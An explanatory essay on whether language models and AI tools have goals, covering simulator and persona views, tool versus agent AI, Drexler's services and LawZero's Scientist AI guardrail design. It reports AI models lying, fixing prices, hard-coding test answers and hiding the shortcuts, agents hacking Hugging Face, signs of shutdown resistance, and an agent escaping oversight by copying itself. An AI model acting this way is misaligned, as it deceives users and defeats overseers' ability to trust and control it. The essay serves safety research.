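Marks and colleagues are less sure than Janus that only characters have goals. They ask whether someone who fully understood the Assistant could still be surprised by what the system does. On the "operating system" view, the answer is essentially no, because the model runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program and has no goals of its own. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled alien monster, the model is an agent with strange goals that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. On a third view, the "actor" view, a second, humanlike character plays the Assistant and may distort the part to suit itself.

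Marks and colleagues consider a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would be hiding information although neither character is lying, so anyone who examined only the characters' intentions would miss it. Marks and colleagues call this the router view, because a simple mechanism chooses which character to run. They think such a mechanism could also work towards an end like keeping users engaged, by switching characters until one of them holds a user's attention.

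They also tested whether preferences show up when the Assistant isn't speaking. They wrote a user's message that promised the Assistant one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, the model consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. Its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

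This result is hard to reconcile with the view that an assistant is still purely a predictor. Pre-training penalises a bias towards welcome outcomes, as in the earlier example of hospital reports, and the base model shows no such bias here, so later training introduced it. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows where the preference is located. The model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may carry over into text written in other voices, or the model may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

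Other evidence suggests the opposite. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it produced the closing lines of a computer file in which that sentence might have appeared, rather than a poem. An agent that wanted to help people would presumably have written the poem.

### Acting on what a character writes

A character simulated by a language model can write text that has real effects. If a scaffold sends an email written by a fictional fraudster, a real person may lose money, even if the model itself never wanted that. Marks and colleagues mention a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The same messages could have had the same effects in a real market.

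Among defenders of the simulator view, Janus grants that actions may be what ultimately matters, and Shanahan and his colleagues warn that a chatbot playing someone desperate to survive could do as much harm as a person who really was desperate. The distinction between the model and its characters still helps to predict how long a goal will last. A character can disappear when the scene changes, and on Janus's account the model has no reason to bring it back. The model may even write the character's defeat, because villains in stories often fail through overconfidence. This is somewhat reassuring for a chatbot whose conversations are short, but much less so for a scaffold that keeps one character on one task for days, since the scene may never change.

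### Is predicting people harder than being one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the word "simulator". In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Anyone can write such a page by picking pairs of primes and multiplying them. A model that predicts the page from left to right gets each product first and has to find the factors, which is far harder when the primes are large.

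Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. Scientists learn a result by running an experiment and then write it down, whereas a model has to predict the result before it appears in the paper. A person making up nonsense words can write whatever comes to mind, but a model has to predict what that particular person will make up. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes and make them on stage without being as error-prone as you are. He concludes that it would be surprising if a model trained on such a task thought the way people do.

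Readers who replied to the post mostly accepted that prediction keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but they disputed what this implies about the model. One pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument is about the training task, while his title is about the system training produces, which may never come close to performing that task perfectly. The difficulty of a task depends on how well it has to be done. For example, predicting every signal from your own retina would take superhuman intelligence, but predicting them well enough to live an ordinary life doesn't.

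Yudkowsky and Janus are closer on the question of goals than Yudkowsky's slogan suggests. Both distinguish a model from the characters it simulates, and both think the model can be far more capable than those characters. Janus compares the model to laws of physics, but laws of physics don't think about what happens next, whereas a network that predicts experiments and other people's nonsense may have to do a lot of problem-solving that none of its characters does. Yudkowsky's argument gives us a reason to expect such problem-solving, but it doesn't show that the problem-solving serves any goal, even prediction.

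### When one character is always there

Janus wrote mainly about models trained only to predict, but most people now use assistants. If the same character appears in every conversation with the same goals, calling it "simulated" may no longer be very informative.

Marks and colleagues give a reason to think that it will stay useful to think in terms of characters. Training an assistant consists almost entirely of dialogues in which it behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Adapting a character that the model can already simulate is an easier way to fit those dialogues than building a new agent from nothing. But reinforcement learning can build an agent from nothing. Programs that started as random networks and learned from no human games have become superhuman at chess and Go, so whatever pursues the win in them is not a character from human text. Marks and colleagues expect that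 more further training will create more opportunities for such agents to form. Their impression is that thinking in terms of characters predicted assistants' behaviour no worse in 2025 than before, even though such training grew substantially that year, but they think this could plausibly change.

It is also unclear how firmly training fixes the character. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent*, nostalgebraist describes a subjective impression that assistants' personalities have become less coherent even as the models have become more capable. If the impression is right, it is evidence against the idea that a single character is becoming steadily more stable. It would also be consistent with something other than a character shaping more of what the models write.

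### Having a goal or simulating someone who has it

Suppose one model wants to win at chess and another consistently simulates a champion who wants to win. In most games they will play the same moves. A tester could tell them apart by putting the champion in a story where a high fever makes him lose. The simulating model should write bad moves, because they fit the story. The model that wants to win has a reason to let him recover, or to have him play better than a feverish man would. Replacing the champion with a novice should reveal a similar difference. If the play stays suspiciously strong, that would suggest that the goal doesn't belong to the character.

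Testing whether the system resists having its instructions replaced would be less informative. A model with a goal might resist, but so might a simulated champion who knows he is a program and wants to go on winning. Asking the Assistant isn't reliable either. One reader of nostalgebraist's essay observed that assistants deny they would resist being shut down, yet sometimes show signs of doing so. The more useful tests, like the coin toss, look at text in which the character isn't speaking. If the character's preferences come to affect everything the model writes, no such text will be left to test. Janus leaves open whether a simulator trained only on the behaviour of a single reward-maximising agent would still differ from such an agent.

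The fact that a language model predicts the next token doesn't settle whether it has goals. Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that calling an AI only a next-token predictor confuses levels of description, because at the level where this is true, people are also predictors of what their senses will register next. People have goals, so a system that works by prediction could have them too. Their goals may still come from different sources. Another reply to nostalgebraist's essay suggests that people take on characters that serve needs they already have, while a language model has no such underlying needs.

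Whether the goal belonged to the model or the character makes no difference to someone affected by a single action. A champion who finds a way to win from every position wants to win, in the behavioural sense, for as long as the simulation runs. The difference matters to people trying to predict or change the system. If a bad goal belongs to the character, developers can try to change it by changing the evidence about who the character is, as they did when they reworded the requests for insecure code. If it belongs to a mechanism that switches between Alice and Bob, making both characters more honest would not change the goal.

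## The view that advanced AI can remain a tool

If developers could build an AI that pursues no goal and only displays answers for people to use, they would not have to ask whose goal it is pursuing. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this kind of AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part.

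Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it has no incentive to trick him into taking one, because his driving a route doesn't raise its score.

### Showing a plan and carrying it out

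Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as two short programs. P stands for whatever the program is asked to maximise, and D for a fixed set of data.

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use D to calculate which action would give the highest P | The same |
| 2 | Show the user that action, its likely results and other high-scoring actions | Carry out the action |

This tool has a world model and also ranks actions by their consequences, but the ranking only determines what appears on the screen. Karnofsky says it is a category error to say such a program wants something, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximize P. A driver using Google Maps will reach her destination from many starting points and despite closed roads, so the two together want to get there in the behavioural sense, but Google Maps does nothing to change her mind if she decides to stay at home.

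Karnofsky thought programmers could choose either version of step 2 whenever step 1 was a separate part of the code, as it was in nearly all the software he knew. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidates with their scores.

The Singularity Institute had already discussed oracles, AIs whose only output is answers to questions. Karnofsky complained that it always pictured them as agents, either hostile ones locked in a box or ones carefully designed to want to be helpful. He thought the helpful kind would be about as hard to build as an AI with good goals in general. A boxed agent that wants to get out has a reason to slant its answers, while a tool has no motive to deceive, though it may misinterpret a question and put the wrong option first.

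Some people objected that a tool would need to collect data, which is already a way of acting on the world. He replied that the tool could work from the data it had and display a proposal for collecting more. Others expected any very advanced AI to come from a program rewriting its own code, and thought such a program would have to be an agent. He saw no reason people couldn't run the rewriting for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool.

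### Whether a search needs a goal

In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. It must choose what to learn and which ideas to follow up, and very few possible ways of doing this lead to brilliant answers. In his example, a person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel any desire, but only because the brain and the watch have been working unnoticed. Karnofsky found the argument vague, with no explanation of why powerful searches couldn't run as tools when existing software already ran that way.

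Karnofsky has the stronger argument within this exchange. A chess program has to select which lines of play to examine first, and one could call this a goal, but it concerns the program's own calculations. Yudkowsky needed a further reason to think that such a goal would extend to the outside world.

Nick Bostrom questioned this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a program clever enough to manage its own search may start planning how to improve it, for example by acquiring more computers. He also worried that a powerful search could find a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended.

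*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his comparison of tools with other designs. An oracle answers questions, a "genie" carries out one command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign" pursues long-range aims on its own. An oracle may be a tool, or it may be an agent that can act only by answering. Bostrom thinks each design could more or less do the work of the others, and that it is less obvious than it seems which designs are safer.

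Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists the problems Bostrom sees with oracles. An oracle with the goal of answering correctly might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or simplify the world so that there is less to get wrong. These problems arise from the oracle's goal, and Karnofsky's tool is meant to have none. But Bostrom also points out that people can misuse an oracle that works perfectly, and the same is true of a tool. On the other hand, an untrustworthy oracle can still be useful when its answers are easy to check. For example, anyone can check two proposed prime factors by multiplying them.

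### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky within months. He allowed that a planning tool might be the best design, but he thought "just make suggestions" sounded safe only because it was stated in English. Karnofsky had also described a more detailed program, which works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the best outcome. Yudkowsky said this required four parts that nobody knew how to write: one to understand the user's wishes, one to predict the results of actions, one to find good plans without trying every action, and one to explain the chosen plan.

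Searching for a plan can be hard even when checking one is easy. It is easy to check whether a series of turns solves a Rubik's Cube, but it took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A planner that outdid people at problems like this would have to do original research and write new programs. Its solutions would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user asked for.

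A wider search is also more likely to find a plan that scores well for a bad reason. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a million gets a top score by wrecking something the score doesn't measure. A program that evaluates 100 plans chosen at random has about a 0.01% chance of finding one. If it evaluates ten million, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%, and the program will then put such a plan at the top of its list. It can do this without any ill will or any desire for the user to accept the plan.

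A user can reject a bad plan if she can see what is wrong with it. Drivers can usually do this with a route, because they know roughly what a good one looks like. Yudkowsky gives harder examples. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner displays a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may not be able to confirm that the protein folds into the predicted shape. *Superintelligence 15*, the guide to Bostrom's book, adds that a short preview of a complicated future has to leave most of it out, and an AI that is mistaken about what people value won't know which details to include.

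Yudkowsky thought the obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, would create a new problem because the program would have to choose its explanations by their effect on the reader. If it scores them by how accurate the reader's beliefs become, it may pick an accurate explanation that does terrible harm. One of his readers imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, is told that death is certain, and kills himself, which removes the disease at no cost. If the program scores explanations by how good their outcomes are, it may mislead people to get a result it rates highly.

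A tool could avoid this by displaying every plan in the same fixed format, as a map does, without considering how the user will react. Such a tool fits Karnofsky's definition better than the program Yudkowsky attacked does. But a fixed format would leave the chess player with billions of continuations to read. Designers can make a tool choose its words for their effect, or they can leave users to make sense of the raw output, and Karnofsky underestimates the drawbacks of both options.

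Yudkowsky concluded that a planning tool would need much the same specialists as a safe agent, because someone who can work out from an agent's mathematics what it will do is also the right person to work out what a planner will recommend.

### Building a tool and following its advice

Karnofsky mainly claims that people can build very intelligent software that has no motives. Yudkowsky's best points concern what happens when people do what the software recommends. Both could be right, because a tool with no motives can still recommend a disastrous plan. Advice from an agent with bad motives can also be safe to follow when anyone can check it.

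The argument in *Tools want to become agents* depends on separating whether an AI represents consequences from whether it is moved by them. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources she controls. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may well be the most capable thing she owns. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal. A companion post, *Tools versus agents*, similarly argues that an AI without preferences can still produce plans that favour using the AI in particular ways.

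The title of the first post is misleading because the argument doesn't require the tool to want anything. The recommendation comes from the user's goal and an accurate estimate of what the AI can do. The user could forbid plans that give the AI a larger role, but she would have to recognise them, and a long plan might expand that role through steps that each look reasonable.

### Drexler's AI services

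Karnofsky had in mind one very capable program. Eric Drexler, whose 2025 essay denies that intelligence brings drives with it, had earlier applied a similar idea to the whole AI industry. His 2019 report calls the result "comprehensive AI services". *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2018), a talk he gave while writing the report, describes AI systems as products that perform tasks with limited time and resources. Some of these tasks are part of AI research, so progress speeds up as AI takes them over. Developers draw on an improving stock of technology, and no single system has to be trying to make itself smarter. One of the services develops new services, which gives the collection the breadth people expect from a general AI.

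Drexler's favourite example is translation. An excellent machine translator needs to know chemistry to translate a chemistry book, and it would do better still if it knew everything about history and human motives. It would still be a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and outputs another, and Drexler denies that such a function is an agent, however much it knows.

Drexler accepts that many services will be agents, such as self-driving cars, but expects them to have bounded tasks. At the highest level, he expects planners to offer options, because people who hold power won't want to give it up. A commander might ask for plans that strike different balances between military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion, and then choose one. Drexler also suggests having a separate model predict what people would object to in each plan. This would catch some bad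 advice, but only where the plan's description includes the objectionable part.

Scott Alexander raises several doubts in *Book Review* (2019), his review of Drexler's report, but reaches no firm conclusion. Some problems, such as defending against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people handle them with common sense drawn from many other areas. Drexler thinks a system with such broad knowledge could still be a service, but Alexander isn't sure. He also wonders whether agents might be easier to train than services, for example if developers let AIs learn by competing in simulated worlds. And he suspects that thinking well may require agent-like choices about what to read or which part of a problem to try first, which brings back Yudkowsky's argument about search.

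Drexler agrees with Bostrom that someone will eventually build a dangerous general agent, and hopes that strong services will be available by then to contain it. His proposal is therefore partly about which kind of AI comes first.

A collection of services may also have a goal that none of its parts has. The robot arm described earlier moved a cup to a chosen place even though its world model had no preference about cups. If a company connects a planning service to services that spend money, write code and check the results, and has them repeat the cycle until profits rise, the combined system may want profit in the behavioural sense. Drexler's limits on time and resources would help only if they applied to the whole cycle as well as to each task in it.

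Part of this picture is now out of date. In 2019 Alexander pointed out that Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were separate AIs, and illustrated the report with a service that could run a campaign but couldn't design a rocket, just as Photoshop can't run a spreadsheet. A single language model now translates, writes code and advises on campaigns, although each of these jobs may still be bounded.

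### Separating the planner from the actor

Owen Cotton-Barratt, drawing on Drexler's work, divides agency into parts that different systems could supply. An agent needs a goal, an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan, and a way to act. In one of his arrangements, a "planning oracle" supplies the understanding and the planning, while a separate actor supplies the goal and carries out the plan. A doctor is the planning oracle for a patient who has tests done and then follows the doctor's instructions at home. A board of directors plays the same role for a company, which has a legal purpose and can sign contracts but relies on the board to do the thinking.

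People can plan for a goal they don't share. For example, a homeowner can work out how to break into her own house, then fit a better lock. Cotton-Barratt thinks planning without ulterior motives is possible in principle, but he concedes that developers may find it hard to build strong general planners without accidentally building in a goal. Someone could also build one in on purpose.

Even a planner without motives offers little protection if the actor carries out every plan automatically, because together they amount to Karnofsky's agent. Any safety comes from what the actor does between receiving a plan and acting on it. Yudkowsky admitted in 2012 that he had thought a lot about what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but had made little progress in stating it precisely.

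### Karnofsky's default, looked at from 2026

Karnofsky said that people should expect general AI to work as a tool by default, because nearly all software could run as a tool and usually did. Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't true even of software in 2012. He noted that computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He argued that people overestimate how much software only makes suggestions because that is the software they see.

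The forum discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) took place when chatbots did little but answer questions. One participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing this, but thought that Gwern's opposite prediction was winning. Gwern had argued that pure tools would be less intelligent and less valuable than agents, and developers were already turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were all promoting AI agents by 2025. When hundreds of agents joined in hacking Hugging Face in July 2026, tools were clearly no longer the default for advanced AI.

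The claim that such AI can run as a tool has held up better. Without a scaffold, a language model still produces text and stops, and people can read the text and do nothing about it. But Karnofsky expected the program to list its options with their scores, so that users could see why one came first. A language model doesn't work through a list that a programmer wrote and can read. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to general AI might rule out a tool mode, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind. Today's networks are more like that copy than like Google Maps, his example of a tool.

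They can also give bad advice for the reason Yudkowsky feared. If Anyone Builds It cites Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when asked for code that would pass certain tests, occasionally wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected. Some users found it had hidden these shortcuts in other files. The model was working as an agent, but a programmer who only asked for the code and installed it herself would have been no better off.

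## Scientist AI: training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Nobody writes a neural network's steps by hand, so developers who want a network without motives have to rely on how they train it. LawZero's Scientist AI is the most developed plan for training such a network. Yoshua Bengio leads the research.

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, which a system can have to different degrees. Affordances are the actions a system can take. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the preference for some outcomes over others described earlier. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. An intelligent system with strong goals still can't affect the world without affordances, and a system without goals has no reason to use its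 affordances to bring about any particular outcome. LawZero wants a system with high intelligence and as few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. But a predictor always has some effect on the world if people act on its answers, so most of the design is meant to limit goal-directedness.

Fornasiere and colleagues set a strict standard for having no preference. In the earlier example of hospital reports, 30% of patients died. If the training loss counted every death twice, the network would minimize its loss by assigning death a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. They would say this network has a preference, because somebody chose to make one outcome count more. It is a preference only in a thin sense, since the network overestimates the probability of death but does nothing to cause it.

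### Recasting text as claims

A network trained directly on human text learns how people pursue goals and also learns to repeat their confident mistakes. LawZero's remedy for both, which it calls "contextualization", is to recast the text to record who said what. For example, the statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth" is true even though Ptolemy was wrong.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give an example from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions. It goes through the recasting like this:

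| Stage | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original text | The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². |
| Training record | In 2025 the Flat Earth Society claimed that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². |
| Hypothesis | It is a fact that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². |

Training treats only the record as known. The network must also assign probabilities to the hypothesis and to other possible explanations of the record, such as that the society's members share a false belief. Since the hypothesis conflicts with most of the other data, its probability should end up close to zero. A user can then use the form reserved for facts to ask about the Earth itself, rather than what somebody would say about it.

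Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements enter the data as facts. Claims in scientific papers enter as statements that someone made. A greeting such as "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is true that someone said it. Moral statements are also recorded as things someone said, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the predictor will find out which of them are right.

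Recording the source of a claim lets the network learn how strongly to count it as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true. A careful source would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, so hearing it from that source raises the probability to 0.9. If a source would make the claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it were true, the probability stays at 0.5, even after a thousand such sources make the claim.

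Recasting doesn't remove knowledge of people's goals. To explain why a character in a novel begs for her life, the network must still represent that she wants to live. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Scientist AI would keep enough information to recover an ordinary language model's next-token predictions. Anyone with full access could therefore use it to simulate characters, as Janus describes. Fornasiere and colleagues propose a public version that accepts only questions about facts and refuses those about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug.

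### Estimating, explaining and withholding

The network's target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from starting with a prior and updating it on all the data:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, D_n is a fixed dataset of n records, and P_0 is the prior, which favours simpler explanations of the world. No computer can calculate P_n exactly, so LawZero would train a network, Q, to reduce a penalty, J, that is zero only when Q agrees with P_n on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "honest", by which they mean that its answers, though possibly wrong, depend on the prior, the data and the model, and not on their consequences.

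A second component, the generator, proposes statements that might help explain something, and Q assigns them probabilities. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close this winter, and the generator proposes that one of its supports is cracked. If Q gives the crack a probability of 0.2, and gives closure a probability of 0.9 with a crack and 0.1 without, the answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If all of Q's probabilities were consistent, the answer would be 0.26 whatever the generator proposed. This is why Fornasiere and colleagues think the generator can be creative, or even misleading, so long as Q is neutral. But a real network won't be perfectly consistent, so a slanted generator could still shift the answer by proposing statements that Q misjudges.

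The guardrail decides whether to release an answer. Designers first describe a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. The guardrail then uses Q to compare two cases:

increase in risk = log-odds of H if the answer is released − log-odds of H if it is withheld

The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold, α. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If an answer would raise the probability of a chemical attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 withholds it. A rise from 50% to 50.1% is the same in percentage points but adds only about 0.004 to the log-odds, so the same guardrail would release the answer. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true for a doctor who needs one quickly.

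The complete system therefore acts on consequences. Q predicts the harm, while the preference for avoiding it is in a few lines of ordinary code, much as the robot arm's goal was in a photograph outside its world model. People can read the code and change the threshold. LawZero plans to use the same check first on the actions of other companies' AI agents.

### Keeping consequences out of training

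Recasting deals with goals that come from the data. Training can also create goals that were never in the data, and consequence invariance is LawZero's defence against this. The rule applies to the penalty J, to the procedure that updates the network, and to the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may favour or disfavour a predictor because of what follows when people use its answers, whether those effects have happened or somebody only expects or wants them. This excludes:

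- reinforcement learning that rewards results in the world or people's approval of an answer
- further training of a released predictor on how its own forecasts turned out
- choosing between saved versions by how accurate they were after release
- training that optimises for expected accuracy in the future

Rewarding a predictor for future accuracy would bring back Bostrom's worry about an oracle simplifying the world to make it easier to predict. Bengio points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that such a system could also improve its accuracy by getting people to give it more computers. He thinks earlier writers on oracles assumed they would be trained this way.

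The network may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalise it for giving a harmful result a probability different from P_n's, but not for giving an answer that leads to the harmful result. Developers may also add what happened after release to a later dataset and train a new predictor on it. Read strictly, the rule would forbid them from using the bad results of a design's forecasts as a reason to drop it, and any company would find that hard to obey.

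Ordinary pre-training already satisfies most of this. LawZero adds the recasting, and it gives up the reinforcement learning that usually comes afterwards.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Imagine swapping possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely, while leaving the past as it is. If σ is a swap of this kind and Q_t is the network after t steps of training, consequence-invariant training satisfies

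Pr(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = Pr(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

In other words, training is just as likely to take a given step when the futures have traded places.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a point that moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. A forecast of "right" makes a step to the right more likely, so forecasts can steer the point. Swapping left and right gives an equally likely future, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat positions on either side of zero as mirror images. It therefore can't steer the point to +5, which would require pushing right from both −3 and +3. It could still steer the point to 0 by pushing right from −3 and left from +3, because those pushes mirror each other. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their definition rules out favouring one of two mirror-image outcomes, but not every kind of steering. They add that the property is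 hard to verify by testing a predictor from outside, and that its exact relation to the plain-language rule remains an open question.

### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

Training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even if nothing in it rewards one. Bengio (2025) argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that this is unlikely. He describes agency as causing something reliably despite chance and opposition, which is close to wanting in the behavioural sense. In Go, for example, perhaps one move in a hundred is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player needs about a hundred such moves to win. A random player would win with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200.

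The 2026 paper applies this to a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 manipulative messages to each. The guardrail would have to misclassify all 10,000 as safe. If each error occurs in 1% of predictors, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all of them is 10^−20000.

LawZero would start from a network with random values, which is very unlikely to have such a pattern of errors. Training then pulls the network towards P_n and penalises errors about harm, and no part of it rewards the network for letting harm through. Bengio and colleagues combine these points in a bound:

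Pr(the predictor is dangerous after t steps) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. The terms on the right depend on sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by their value of J, so that predictors in the same band are about equally far from P_n. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

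Suppose that at the start, at most one in a trillion predictors in any band is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a billion at every stage of training. If training could make them a trillion times more common, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times its initial value, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The average over the bands therefore can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

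The theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite and that training never reaches a set of predictors that had zero probability at the start. Nearly all the work is in arguing that the two numbers are small. For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence invariance and on a prior and dataset that nobody chose in order to bring about some result. They must also assume that the guardrail, if it used P_n itself, would keep the total risk below A_safe, since many individually acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk.

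They offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, Q approaches P_n, so the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses P_n. This result does not cover a predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

### Rarity argued but not measured

The figure for the chatbot depends heavily on the errors being independent, and one flaw could cause all of them. The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. A network that never learned to distinguish the two cases would give both the same probability, so the estimated increase in risk from releasing an answer would be zero and the guardrail would approve every answer. If 1% of predictors have this flaw, at least 1% make all 10,000 errors. Training should correct the flaw, because the paper requires J to give weight to the guardrail's questions,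 but the calculation doesn't estimate how often training would fail to correct it.

Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative. Their more careful argument is geometric. A predictor can deviate from P_n on a vast number of questions, but only a few matter for any particular harm. If 10,000 questions out of a billion matter, then on average a hundred-thousandth of a random deviation's squared size falls on them. But they concede that this advantage can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary widely while staying in the same band. A flaw shared by thousands of answers could well lie in such a direction.

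Nobody has measured R_shell or C_bad for a real network, and it isn't clear how anyone could. A network with random values will practically never predict well, so sampling random networks won't show how many of the good predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors in narrow bands. They accept that finding none wouldn't prove that such predictors are rare, though finding many would refute that claim.

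The online discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* raises the possibility that the best predictor is itself a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. The argument is that such systems are more general than collections of simple rules, so they may predict the data better. One participant objected that developers usually fit predictors to past observations rather than starting with an agent and giving it the job of predicting. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agent of this kind would either show up in its explanations or have to make many coordinated errors, which would raise its loss.

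The paper's reply is weaker when a few errors are enough to cause harm. A predictor that is wrong about ten questions in a billion has almost the same loss as one that is right about all of them. The paper limits its claims to harms that require many errors or very large ones, and it counts escape from human oversight as one of these harms. But if the predictor is guarding a capable AI agent, a single wrongly approved command might let the agent copy itself to another computer.

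The recasting step is also unfinished. The paper lists requirements for it but no complete algorithm, and somebody has to decide which records count as facts. After Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member warned that attackers could exploit the way the system labels statements as true. Bengio replied that LawZero would label a statement as a fact only when it was sure. The paper adds that a planted falsehood would enter the data as a claim and compete with other explanations, although attacks on the recasting program itself could still succeed.

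Another listener asked which part was most likely to be difficult, and Bengio said it was the meaning of the hypotheses. Most of the data outside mathematics and science consists of claims, so the network will rarely see a confirmed fact about, say, politics. "It is a fact that x" might then mean something like "sensible people say x" to the network. Bengio has arguments against this but said he couldn't completely rule it out. The paper proposes checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

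All the paper's probabilities of harm come from P_n, including those that determine which predictors count as dangerous. If the data don't show that a chemical is poisonous, P_n may give a low probability to the harm it causes, and a predictor that recommends the chemical would then not count as dangerous.

### Building an agent on the predictor

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The last exception is large because such an agent is easy to build. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explains that a program can use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then choose the best one. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalls that people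 used to object to the plan for this reason.

Bengio now treats it as an advantage, since it gives companies the agents they want. The danger, which Yudkowsky found in planning tools, is that a program searching through enough actions will find some that score well only because the predictor has misjudged them. Bengio proposes using one network both to choose actions and to judge harm, and training it to avoid areas where its judgements of harm are uncertain. He says the same kind of mathematics can give such an agent similar guarantees, but the 2026 paper leaves agents to future work.

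It is also uncertain whether an agent like this could match one trained on the results of its own actions. Wiblin observed that language models a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and needed much more training to become useful at such tasks. Bengio replied that the Scientist AI could learn from recordings of what other agents did and what happened next. He also pointed out that pre-training, which his method resembles, works very well, and he thinks reasoning in explicit steps could even make the system more capable than its rivals.

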